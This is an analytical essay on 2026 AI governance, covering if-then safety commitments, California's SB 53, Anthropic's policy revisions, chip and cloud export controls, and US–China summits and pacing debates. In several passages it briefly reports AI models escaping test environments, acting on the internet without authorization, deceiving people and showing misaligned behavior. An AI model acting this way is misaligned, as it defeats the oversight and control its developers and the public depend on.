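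The tripwire on AI research matters most because crossing it could quickly lead to crossing the others. A leading company had at most a few hundred frontier researchers in 2024, and Karnofsky estimated that AI able to replace them could be equivalent to adding hundreds of thousands more. Progress might then become too fast for anyone to prepare protections one at a time. A company or country a few months ahead could also gain far more capable models than anyone else, so this tripwire concerns the balance of power as much as safety.

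A critic can object that people keep redrawing such lines. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* imagines someone promising in 2020 to pause if AI seemed to deceive people or pretended to share their goals. Models have since done these things or come close, and companies have kept building. The imagined promise is much vaguer than Karnofsky's tripwires, which are tied to specific damage. But the essay makes a fair point that people easily get used to behavior that would once have alarmed them. Precise wording also doesn't help if the company that wrote a threshold can raise it.

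### California's report and law

California gave these promises some legal force. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophe. He asked Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley, and Cuéllar, then Carnegie's president, to help develop a sounder basis for regulation. Scott Singer was one of the two lead writers of the resulting *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, published in June 2025.

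The report argues mainly that the public knows too little about what developers do, and it takes no position on any particular bill. It cites the tobacco industry as a warning, because cigarette companies knew about the harm long before they admitted it. The report recommends that developers disclose their safety practices, that outside researchers be allowed to test models, and that the state protect whistleblowers and collect incident reports.

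State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the vetoed bill, was already sponsoring a smaller one, SB 53, when the report came out. Weeks later, he added transparency requirements to it and said he was following the report's recommendations. Newsom signed the bill that September, and his office also credited the report. These statements are good evidence that the report influenced the law, stronger than a resemblance between the two texts would be, although politicians tend to cite experts who agree with them.

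Since January 2026 the California law has required the largest developers to publish a framework explaining how they judge whether a model could cause a catastrophe and what they will do about it. They must follow this framework and report serious incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. Fines can reach $1 million per violation. The law does not require independent audits, and each company sets its own thresholds. A company may also change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law therefore makes if-then commitments harder to ignore than they were in 2024, though companies can still revise them almost as easily.

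### How the commitments stand in 2026

Anthropic rewrote its commitments on February 24, 2026, in the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic (2026) said it was reinforcing what had worked and making its decisions more transparent. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz lists the commitments it dropped, including a promise not to move ahead if doing so would be dangerous. The company argued that, given the competition, blindly keeping this promise would not make the world safer.

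Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic in early 2025, advocated the change. According to Mowshowitz, Karnofsky now thinks specific commitments were a mistake and prefers aspirational goals. In the comments on Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), one reader wrote that Anthropic employees had repeatedly described the old policy as an explicit commitment that outsiders should hold the company to. Another cited the Carnegie paper as evidence that Karnofsky's position had been inconsistent.

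That criticism is fair, but he acknowledged the weakness in his 2024 paper. He wrote that voluntary promises would not stop companies from racing toward large commercial opportunities, and that governments should regulate developers more strictly than developers would regulate themselves. He also described an "escape clause," which would free a company from its promises if a rival that had made none was close to building more capable models. He presented this as an exception for an emergency that he hoped was not imminent. Seventeen months later, Anthropic changed the policy as a whole because of competition.

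Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July 8, is organized around recommendations for the whole industry, a safety roadmap, and risk reports with provisions for outside review. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the AI governance research center GovAI, concludes that honesty about constraints is better than commitments a company won't keep. GovAI also worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies without adding anything in return. Eleven other companies have adopted similar frameworks since Anthropic published the first in 2023.

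As written, DeepSeek's December policy, which includes red lines, now looks closer to Karnofsky's original idea than Anthropic's policy does. But DeepSeek has not yet had to give up an important release to follow its policy.

### Countries without frontier AI

The Carnegie scholars who study AI as a source of national power treat catastrophe as a secondary concern. In *The AI Divide*, a *Foreign Affairs* essay, Winter-Levy and Leicht (2026) argue that the United States and China could leave most other countries behind. The two countries employ 70 percent of the world's top machine learning researchers and control 90 percent of its computing power. The essay is mainly about "middle powers" such as France, India and Britain, which are rich or capable enough to use advanced AI widely but can't build the best models.

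Their central claim is that a country cannot stockpile AI. Suppose hospitals in one of these countries rely on an American model to read scans. The health ministry can store a year's supply of medicine, but every scan goes to servers that an American company controls and that Washington could order it to shut off. Local data centers only partly solve this, because the chips wear out and the models need updates from abroad. The country also remains exposed to AI-assisted crime and job losses, whether or not it shares in the benefits.

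Winter-Levy and Leicht see three ways to keep access. A country can ally closely with one of the two powers, as Britain seems to be doing with the United States. It can deal with both, as Malaysia does, but only as long as neither forces it to choose. Or it can try to build frontier models itself, which France says it wants to do but has not funded on the necessary scale. Whichever it chooses, it also needs something the great powers can't easily replace. The Dutch company ASML has this in its chipmaking machines, which every advanced chip factory continually needs. India's professional data is a weaker asset because a buyer needs to copy it only once.

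They advise Washington to make alliance attractive by promising lasting access and not using AI as a threat, but acknowledge that recent American behavior makes such a promise hard to believe. In December 2025, for example, the United States reportedly suspended a technology deal with Britain over food safety standards.

The best objection is that countries can stockpile some AI, because neither Washington nor Beijing can switch off a model that a government has already downloaded. *Sovereignty by Download*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI, points out that anyone can download Chinese open models, adapt them to local languages and run them without a giant data center. Researchers in Montreal have trained a version of Alibaba's Qwen on 20 African languages.

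A downloaded model does become outdated, and Winter-Levy and Leicht say their argument depends on how much a small gap in quality matters. The gap hardly matters for translating a clinic's leaflets, but it could matter a great deal for defending a power grid against attackers with the newest models. The essay is therefore more convincing about security than about ordinary economic use. Leicht was more hopeful three days later. In the Carnegie paper *The Race Worth Winning*, Leicht and Ball (2026) argue that middle powers can compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies.

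### Controlling chips that nobody ships

Since Trump's first term, the United States has restricted China's access to advanced chip technology. But a company can use a chip without owning it. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026), a Carnegie article from May, describes how the Shanghai startup INF Tech used about 2,300 of Nvidia's leading chips through a data center in Indonesia. Tencent signed a $1.2 billion deal with a Japanese provider for access to 15,000 such chips. This kind of remote access was legal, even when the data center was in the United States.

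The main argument for closing this gap is that it is inconsistent to ban the sale of a chip but allow its rental. Tan expects Washington will eventually have to restrict cloud access if it wants to keep frontier AI from China, but he spends about as much of the article on the reasons to wait.

The strongest objection is that the United States can cut off China's access to American cloud computing only once. If it does so while the benefit is small, it will have nothing left to threaten when Chinese AI becomes more dangerous, and China will have more reason to make its own chips. China can also retaliate. It controls 93 percent of the world's magnet manufacturing, which American weapons makers depend on, and in 2025 it responded to wider export controls by restricting rare earths. American intelligence agencies might also lose a source of information, because US law lets them collect information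 on foreign customers from American cloud providers.

Enforcement would also be difficult. A Chinese developer could rent through shell companies or spread one training run over several data centers. Tan suggests identity checks for customers on the US trade blacklist and their affiliates, and audits for anyone who rents more than a set amount of computing power. Ordinary users, such as video services, would face neither.

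Six months later, on November 19, the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, put a new rule into force. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule requires a license for advanced chips in data centers that provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China. The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many American companies.

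In its press release, BIS (2026) says the new rule aims to prevent companies from getting around existing restrictions through data centers in third countries. Tan had warned against closing only that route, because Chinese companies could then rent from data centers in the United States, where he thought the bureau had few powers without a new law. As of May, a bill to grant those powers had passed the House but not the Senate. The rule also tests his worry that tighter American conditions may persuade data center owners in Southeast Asia to buy Chinese chips once enough are available.

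Tan has also criticized how Washington decides which chips can be sold to China. His article "The Right Way to Sell Chips to China," summarized on AI Frontiers' *Noah Tan* page, argues that the rules should keep America ahead in total computing power instead of keeping China's chips a generation behind. Suppose a new chip does twice the work of an older one. If Washington banned only the new chip, China could still buy 200,000 older ones, which would do the work of 100,000 new ones.

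A limit on the total makes sense arithmetically, but it is harder to enforce than a ban on a product because officials would have to estimate how many chips China makes, smuggles and rents. The US government has so far kept judging chips by type. In January 2026 it began reviewing sales to China of chips such as Nvidia's H200 case by case instead of presuming refusal, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. Exporters must certify, among other things, that US supply is sufficient and that safeguards against remote access are in place. By May, Tan was describing Beijing's response as lukewarm.

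### Where safety and competition pull together or apart

A technological lead gives developers time to be cautious. If American developers are a year ahead of Chinese ones, one of them can spend three months fixing a model's safeguards and still be in front. With a lead of one month, it has to choose between fixing the safeguards and staying ahead. Chip controls that slow Chinese developers therefore make it easier for American ones to keep an if-then commitment, and less likely that they will need an escape clause. But companies with a long lead may still choose not to wait. Anthropic changed its policy while American models were still ahead, and American companies also compete with one another.

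Both groups of scholars want developers to protect their models' weights. Karnofsky feared that a thief would run a stolen model without precautions, and he wanted security strong enough to resist foreign intelligence services. Winter-Levy and Leicht want security standards that would let Washington share its most sensitive models with allies. Tan's proposed customer checks could also serve safety, since an inspector would need similar records to find the largest training runs.

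The conflict is sharpest over China. A safety agreement would require each side to know something about the other's models, but cutting Chinese companies off from foreign clouds removes one of the few ways Americans might see what those companies are training. It also speeds up China's move to domestic chips, which American officials can't track or withhold. The trade blacklist already hampers American cooperation with the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. Chinese officials who see controls as an attempt to hold their country back have reason to suspect that an American proposal to limit dangerous models has the same purpose.

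Controls could instead give Washington something to offer in safety talks. Tan notes that even the legal power to restrict cloud computing could win concessions. So far, though, the Trump administration has traded restraint on export controls partly for rare earths, and it can't easily offer the same restraint again in safety talks.

The two groups' aims also conflict over open models. If a model could guide a beginner in making a weapon, Karnofsky's reasoning would favor keeping its weights private, because users can remove any safeguard once the weights are public. But downloadable weights are a middle power's best protection against being cut off. A strict safety rule would therefore make countries such as India more dependent on Washington and Beijing, unless it came with the guaranteed access that Winter-Levy and Leicht ask for. Neither Karnofsky's two papers nor "The AI Divide" explains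 how to reconcile safety with access.

### The authors' ties to AI companies

Karnofsky disclosed at the end of both papers that he was married to the president of Anthropic and had a financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI through her. His wife, Daniela Amodei, is the sister of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Karnofsky also thanked people at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind for discussions, and used Anthropic's policy as one of his three models for an if-then commitment.

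Cuéllar's ties to Anthropic came later. In January 2026, while still Carnegie's president, he joined the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which selects members of its board. Anthropic (2026) said that trustees have no financial stake in the company and that he planned to leave Carnegie in July for Stanford. On August 4 the company instead named him its first chief global affairs officer, in charge of policy and government relations. Anthropic said he left the trust to take the job. He reports to Daniela Amodei, according to *Anthropic names global affairs chief to tackle AI policy* (Dastin, 2026).

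The 2023 proposal for a scientific panel on AI had closer ties to companies from the start. Dario Amodei signed it as head of Anthropic and Mustafa Suleyman as head of Inflection AI, a startup he left the next year to run Microsoft's consumer AI business. Eric Schmidt had been chief executive of Google. Jason Matheny of RAND was then one of the first trustees of Anthropic's trust and stepped down in December 2023.

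These connections don't show that a company dictated any of the work. The California report came out seven months before Cuéllar joined the trust, and he led it with two other academics. Karnofsky asked for regulation stricter than companies would choose, which a company's lobbyist would not normally do. Tan treats cloud controls evenhandedly and argues for selling some chips to China, whereas Dario Amodei publicly supports strict controls.

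The ties matter more for the assumptions behind each proposal. Karnofsky assumes that companies will keep building more capable models and asks what protections they need at each stage. The 2023 signatories wanted a panel that protected developers' secrets. Both choices may be reasonable, but they suit companies that are already in the lead.

Funding is harder to trace than employment, because Carnegie depends on donors but Karnofsky's papers and Tan's article do not name the research's funders. Tan's article appeared while Cuéllar was both Carnegie's president and a trustee at Anthropic, which has a direct interest in how much computing power its Chinese competitors can rent. The article's page carries Carnegie's usual notice that the views are the author's own, but does not mention the trust.

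## The 2026 US–China summits and the debate on slowing AI

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times between May and November 2026, in Beijing, Washington and Shenzhen, and AI came up each time. During the same months, the heads of several leading American AI companies began asking for "pacing," meaning slower development of the most capable models so that safety work and oversight could catch up. Carnegie's scholars covered these events mostly in short commentaries, some written within days. The commentaries rely more on their writers' judgment than Carnegie's studies of Chinese regulations do.

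### Singer's agenda for the Beijing summit

In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, published on May 13, the day before the Beijing meeting, Singer (2026) urged the two governments to begin talks limited to the most extreme risks, and to start with testing. Carmakers crash-test a car before selling it, but there are few agreed tests for AI, and a model can change after release as developers update it and users discover new abilities. American and Chinese experts could compare how they organize their red teams.

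Each side would withhold the prompts it uses to get sensitive data out of a model, and specialist knowledge in fields such as biology. Singer wanted American developers to help their government avoid giving away secrets, though he warned officials to keep the companies' interests in mind. The limits could be hard to keep, because to judge whether the other side has a good test of whether a model would help someone work with a pathogen, a team would need to see some of the questions, and a good question already contains some of the knowledge Singer wanted withheld. The two sides could discuss other matters, such as how many testers to hire, without revealing much.

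He also rejected larger bargains, arguing that the United States should not ease its chip controls in return for Chinese promises on safety and should not seek a general truce in the AI competition.

The only earlier round of official talks, in Geneva in 2024, had achieved little. According to Singer, the Biden administration sent technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while China sent foreign policy experts who wanted export controls lifted. He thought 2026 was a much better time for talks. Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had found security flaws that experts had missed for decades, and he expected Chinese models to have similar abilities soon. He also said China was investing more in safety, citing the Shanghai AI Laboratory, whose tests for extreme risks gave results that Anthropic's cofounder Jack Clark called similar to his own company's. This suggests that Chinese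 scientists could take part in the talks Singer wanted, but Beijing might still send foreign policy experts instead, as it did in Geneva.

At the Beijing summit, the United States and China agreed to talk about AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would "set up a protocol" on best practices for keeping powerful models away from nonstate actors, and a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson confirmed that the governments would hold a dialogue. Both statements appear in ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?*, a collection of expert comments. One contributor suggested that the two countries might first agree on something small, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA.

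Anthropic's Mythos model seems to have done much to bring this about. In April the company said the model was too great a cybersecurity risk to release publicly, and some members of the Trump administration then began to say that some regulation might be prudent. Chinese officials asked for access to the model but did not get it, according to ChinaFile. Both governments had a practical reason to talk, because each could imagine someone using such a model against it.

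### The Washington visit

Xi's state visit to Washington lasted from September 23 to 25. Prescott (2026) judged it a missed chance in *Trump Had the Chance to Address U.S.-China AI Safety*, a commentary from Carnegie's American Statecraft program. He wrote that people would remember the summit as a "fatal blunder" if a more harmful AI incident came before any meaningful restraint.

He makes his case mainly by contrasting the ceremony with the news. The heads of American AI companies came to the White House for a state dinner, not for negotiations. Around the same time, OpenAI said it had paused training of its most capable models after one broke out of its test environment and acted on the internet without authorization. According to Anthropic's own figures, its latest model showed misaligned behavior at least 1.5 percent of the time. In his speech to the UN two days before the dinner, Trump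 had compared concerns about AI safety to climate change and other things he calls hoaxes.

Prescott also doubted the visit's one apparent achievement, a hotline for AI emergencies. He wrote that it might only be an arrangement for Bessent and a Chinese vice premier to phone each other, and cited a report that China had been noncommittal.

News reports support most of this, but not the point about China. According to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026), the White House announced late on September 25 a channel for reporting incidents and a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next meeting by November. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) shows that China confirmed both the next day, four days before Prescott's article came out.

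*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements. They are nearly identical, but the Americans write "super intelligence," Trump's preferred name for AI, where the Chinese write "AI." The White House had said both sides agreed to use Trump's term, and this mismatch is a small reason for caution about other agreements that only one side has reported.

Prescott was right that the channel had little substance. Berkowitz noted that it was unclear which incidents were serious enough to use it, or what each side would tell the other. In mid-November there was still no public information about who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). If an American model escaped during a test and got into a Chinese hospital's computers, nothing the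 governments have published would settle whether Washington had to report it, or how quickly.

Prescott writes that after meeting Xi, Trump wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and said this was China's position too. *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026) dates the remark to before the talks. If Lee is right, it shows what Trump intended, not what Xi had agreed to. During the visit, Xi called for joint work against the misuse of AI and said the technology must stay under human control.

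China's commerce ministry said the new dialogue held its first session during trade talks shortly before the visit, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). That setting is awkward for Singer's agenda because trade negotiators routinely exchange concessions in one area for concessions in another, and he had warned against exchanging chips for safety. The ministry's account does not mention any scientists.

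*The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier*, a report from the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank in Washington, urged the two governments to use the September dialogue to discuss slowing AI. Lee points out that neither government agreed to slow anything. *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026), a Manila Times report, describes the visit as "marked more by pomp than substance," which is close to Prescott's description.

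### What Shenzhen added

Bessent's plans for the next summit were closer to Singer's proposal. In a speech on November 10, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, during a gathering of Asia-Pacific leaders. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi asked for the two countries to coordinate on safety. The next day Trump said they had agreed to "do some joint guardrails," as jacquesthibs quotes him in *Trump on superintelligence* (2026). Bessent said on television that the two leaders had also agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump,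 Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

An agreement on military decisions would go well beyond the one Xi reached with Joe Biden in late 2024, which covered only human control of nuclear weapons. But jacquesthibs writes that China's record of the meeting is short and adds little detail. Udinmwen (2026) writes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the arrangement would work. It is also unclear whether the separate dialogue session that both sides had promised for November took place.

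Prescott's assessment of the September visit now looks a little harsh, since the visit led to further talks. But nothing the two governments have published requires developers in either country to change anything.

### Amodei's call for pacing

On September 12, less than two weeks before Xi arrived in Washington, Anthropic's chief executive called for slower AI development in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He argues that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026 and that investing in safety is no longer enough. He wants developers to improve their models more slowly so that efforts to prevent harm can keep up. He lists loss of control, cyberattacks, bioterrorism and economic disruption among the dangers, and says that commercial competition can make them worse.

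Others had said similar things that summer, including OpenAI's Sam Altman and more than a thousand employees of AI companies. Amodei's essay had a larger effect, partly because of what he wrote about China. *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2026) reports his warning that the United States can slow down only as far as its companies' lead over authoritarian governments, mainly China's, allows. To protect that lead, he asked for tighter controls on chip exports to China and a crackdown on distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers.

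The plan's advantage is that American companies could begin without Chinese consent. But once the American lead runs out, a slowdown would need China's cooperation. By then, the United States would have spent months or years tightening controls that Beijing sees as hostile.

According to Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Altman and Elon Musk responded favorably to the essay. Karpf agrees that commercial incentives are pushing companies into a dangerous race, but he does not want the industry to regulate itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to go public. A company in the lead has less to lose than its rivals if everyone slows down together, so his suspicion is reasonable even if Amodei is sincere.

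In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed principles for legislation. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists five: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators with the same kind of access as employees, a speed limit on AI that develops its own successors, and pacing. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei's opening asserts that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job, but hardly argues for it.

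### What a slowdown would require

In *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, published three days after the first essay, Leicht and Singer (2026) explained how much a slowdown would still require. Leicht said companies would have to agree on what counts as paced development. They could set limits on what models can do, on computing power, or on how they divide their resources between running current models and developing new ones.

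Any of these definitions could leave a loophole. Suppose a company that uses 60 percent of its computing power to develop new models agrees to cut that share to 30 percent. If AI tools then make its research twice as efficient, it can progress as fast as before without breaking its promise.

Someone would also have to check compliance. Leicht thought the most obvious choice was Amodei's idea of embedded evaluators, independent people who can see a company's internal models, logs and communications. Government agencies could do some of this work, or companies could investigate one another. The US government would then need to remove legal barriers to coordination, turn the industry's standard into law so that no company could abandon it, and eventually extend it to other countries. Leicht saw little prospect of that. Trump was not interested, Congress seemed unlikely to act in time, and some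 people argued that the president could use antitrust law to stop companies from coordinating. Leicht said that if even one major developer refused to slow down, the world would face almost as much risk as before.

Singer emphasized the tools for checking such promises, which nearly 1,400 employees of AI companies had requested in an open statement. The science is still early, and it is not yet clear what is technically possible. Checking is harder between countries, because neither Washington nor Beijing is likely to let the other's evaluators read the internal messages of its best AI company. A slowdown that included China would therefore need a method that reveals much less.

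Singer thought Beijing's immediate rejection of the idea probably reflected geopolitics and might change as Chinese companies saw more evidence of catastrophic risk in their own models. Moonshot's Kimi K3 had already got around the restrictions of a British test environment in August, but that single incident was evidently not enough to change Beijing's position.

### How China reacted

Chinese officials responded to Amodei within days. On September 14 Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, dismissed the American debate as "fear-mongering" that would hamper sound global governance, according to *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026). The nationalist newspaper Global Times called the essay a "Cold War script."

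Sheehan and Zhuang examined these attacks and the wider discussion in China in a study published on November 19. Editorials in the Global Times and China Daily described Amodei's proposal as a plan to hold Chinese companies back with export controls, then use the resulting lead to build a global safety regime without China. The newspapers also accused American companies and security officials of smearing China to justify export controls, enormous spending and rules that would keep out smaller American competitors.

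The Global Times soon extended the accusation to Americans who opposed Amodei. In *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), Chinese experts say that both the Americans who want to slow AI down and those who don't are trying to contain China. But the experts also ask the major economies to coordinate more on AI.

Sheehan and Zhuang found that the official attacks hardly dealt with pacing itself and concentrated on how Amodei and others talk about China. This fits Sheehan and Zhuang's view that the party will always respond to an attack on itself before it considers a policy proposal that comes with one.

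Coverage in China's business and technology press was calmer. Much of it reported American executives' positions and described the different camps. Many skeptics questioned Amodei's motives, and others doubted that his plan was feasible. Karpf and Leicht had raised both doubts in the United States. Some influential members of China's AI policy community told Sheehan and Zhuang that they were increasingly worried about frontier risks and interested in pacing as one possible response.

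### Rejection or skepticism

Sheehan and Zhuang conclude that much of the Chinese technology and policy community is skeptical of pacing, and "in no way embracing pacing," but has not rejected it outright on geopolitical grounds. Skeptics might change their minds if Chinese companies also benefited, or if someone found a reliable way to check compliance, while people who regard every American call for restraint as a trap would reject pacing even on those terms.

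The public record gives this some support. In June and July, before Amodei's essay, Chinese media covered several American calls for a slowdown without provoking any official statement. Officials attacked a proposal only after one came with demands for tougher chip controls. But Amodei's essay also received far more attention in the United States, and it came out shortly before a summit, when the foreign ministry was bound to face questions about it. The ministry may have made no statement in July because no one important had asked it about the earlier calls.

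The party's theoretical journal, *Qiushi*, provides better evidence of concern about the risks. In mid-November it published a warning that in an "intelligence explosion," AI could develop goals contrary to human expectations and threaten human survival. Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk in an outlet this authoritative, according to a post by jacquesthibs. But the article does not call for slowing down, and some readers may see it as the journal's view rather than a change of policy. According to the same post, the developer Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training," which is close to what Amodei wants to limit.

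The evidence of interest in pacing itself comes mostly from the private conversations. Its value depends on how many people Sheehan and Zhuang spoke with, who they were and how they were chosen, and outsiders can't check any of this. People who agree to discuss AI risk with an American researcher are probably more interested in cooperation than their colleagues, and they may overstate their interest out of politeness. But they can also say things in private that would be risky to publish now that the foreign ministry has called the subject fearmongering. Sheehan has interviewed Chinese policy advisers for years, and his work on the delivery riders shows that such sources can be well informed. The conversations are good evidence that some influential people are interested in pacing, but weak evidence of how common that interest is.

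A public statement after the study points the other way. On December 2, Gao Wen told a forum in Hong Kong that "development is paramount" and that China should not restrict it "simply because of one concern or another" (South China Morning Post, cited in Faisal 2026, *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*). Gao, the laboratory director who co-wrote the 2021 warning that self-improving AI would be catastrophic by default, knows the argument for caution well. He wants regulators to make AI systems trustworthy without holding back the technology. He rejects pacing more on economic and technical grounds than on geopolitical ones, and he might give the same answer to a proposal that never mentioned China.

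Lee, of the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American group that studies technological competition, doubts that the people worried about frontier risks have much power. She says Americans argue about safety versus speed, while the main tension in China is between speed and political control. The government wants more than 70 percent adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027, and the agencies responsible for security and industry have far more authority than the scientists who study loss of control. In September, the minister of state security listed six kinds of AI risk, starting with faked media that could stir up unrest, and called for stronger party leadership and better domestic technology in response. Lee does not dispute Sheehan and Zhuang's account of what their contacts think, but if she is right, those contacts would have trouble turning their interest into policy.

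### Two arguments against cooperation

Beijing refused to slow down AI development, but it was still willing to talk. In September, twelve days after the foreign ministry complained of fearmongering, China confirmed the dialogue and the incident channel. Sheehan and Zhuang wrote partly to correct the view, held by some Americans, that Beijing's response to Amodei proves it has ruled out working together on AI safety.

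A more careful version of the argument is only about the slowdown. Thompson (2026), in *How China Thinks About AI*, says he often hears that America must slow down before it builds something it can't control, but can't do so unless China does, and China won't. The claim that China won't slow down is a prediction, and the public evidence for it is currently fairly strong. The claim that America can't slow down unless China does is weaker. Amodei argues that a country with a lead can accept some delay even if its rival continues at full speed.

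Others worry that the United States would lose its lead by cooperating. House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that a moratorium on AI development would have that effect, Qi reports, and Trump gave the same reason for his reluctance to add guardrails. Both were mainly objecting to restrictions on American companies. Critics of the talks themselves have a narrower concern, according to ChinaFile. They say Beijing has a history of dissembling in arms control and military talks and could use a dialogue as a pretext for complaining about export controls.

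This criticism is plausible, because roughly the same thing happened in Geneva. But the harm from bad faith would depend on the agreement. The United States would lose little by describing some of its testing methods, even if China described its own dishonestly, whereas American companies could lose months of their lead if China secretly broke a promise to slow down. The risk of bad faith is therefore a good reason to insist on verification before any slowdown, but not to refuse the kind of talks Singer proposed.

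So far the talks have not visibly weakened American chip controls. The new rule on overseas data centers that rent computing power to Chinese companies took effect on November 19, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen.

### Carnegie's unofficial talks

Carnegie also plays a small part in this diplomacy through the unofficial "Track 2" dialogues that Singer convenes between American and Chinese AI experts. These dialogues can help prepare for official meetings. Before the Geneva meeting, for example, the experts could have learned that one government wanted to discuss extreme risks and the other wanted to discuss chips.

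It is unknown what the Carnegie dialogues have achieved. Singer's biographical note on his May article mentions them without naming participants or results, and there seems to be no public account of what participants discussed. Confidentiality helps people speak freely, especially in China, but it prevents outsiders from judging whether the meetings are worthwhile. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, where Andrew Yao and Yoshua Bengio have met, publish joint statements, so outsiders can at least see what the scientists agreed on.

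Bessent's plan to exchange testing methods resembles Singer's proposal from six months earlier, but this does not show that Carnegie influenced it. Testing is an obvious place to start, and after Mythos the US government had its own reasons to care about what models can do before they are released. Singer organizes unofficial talks, so he has a professional interest in official ones, which is relevant to his argument that the time is right for them.
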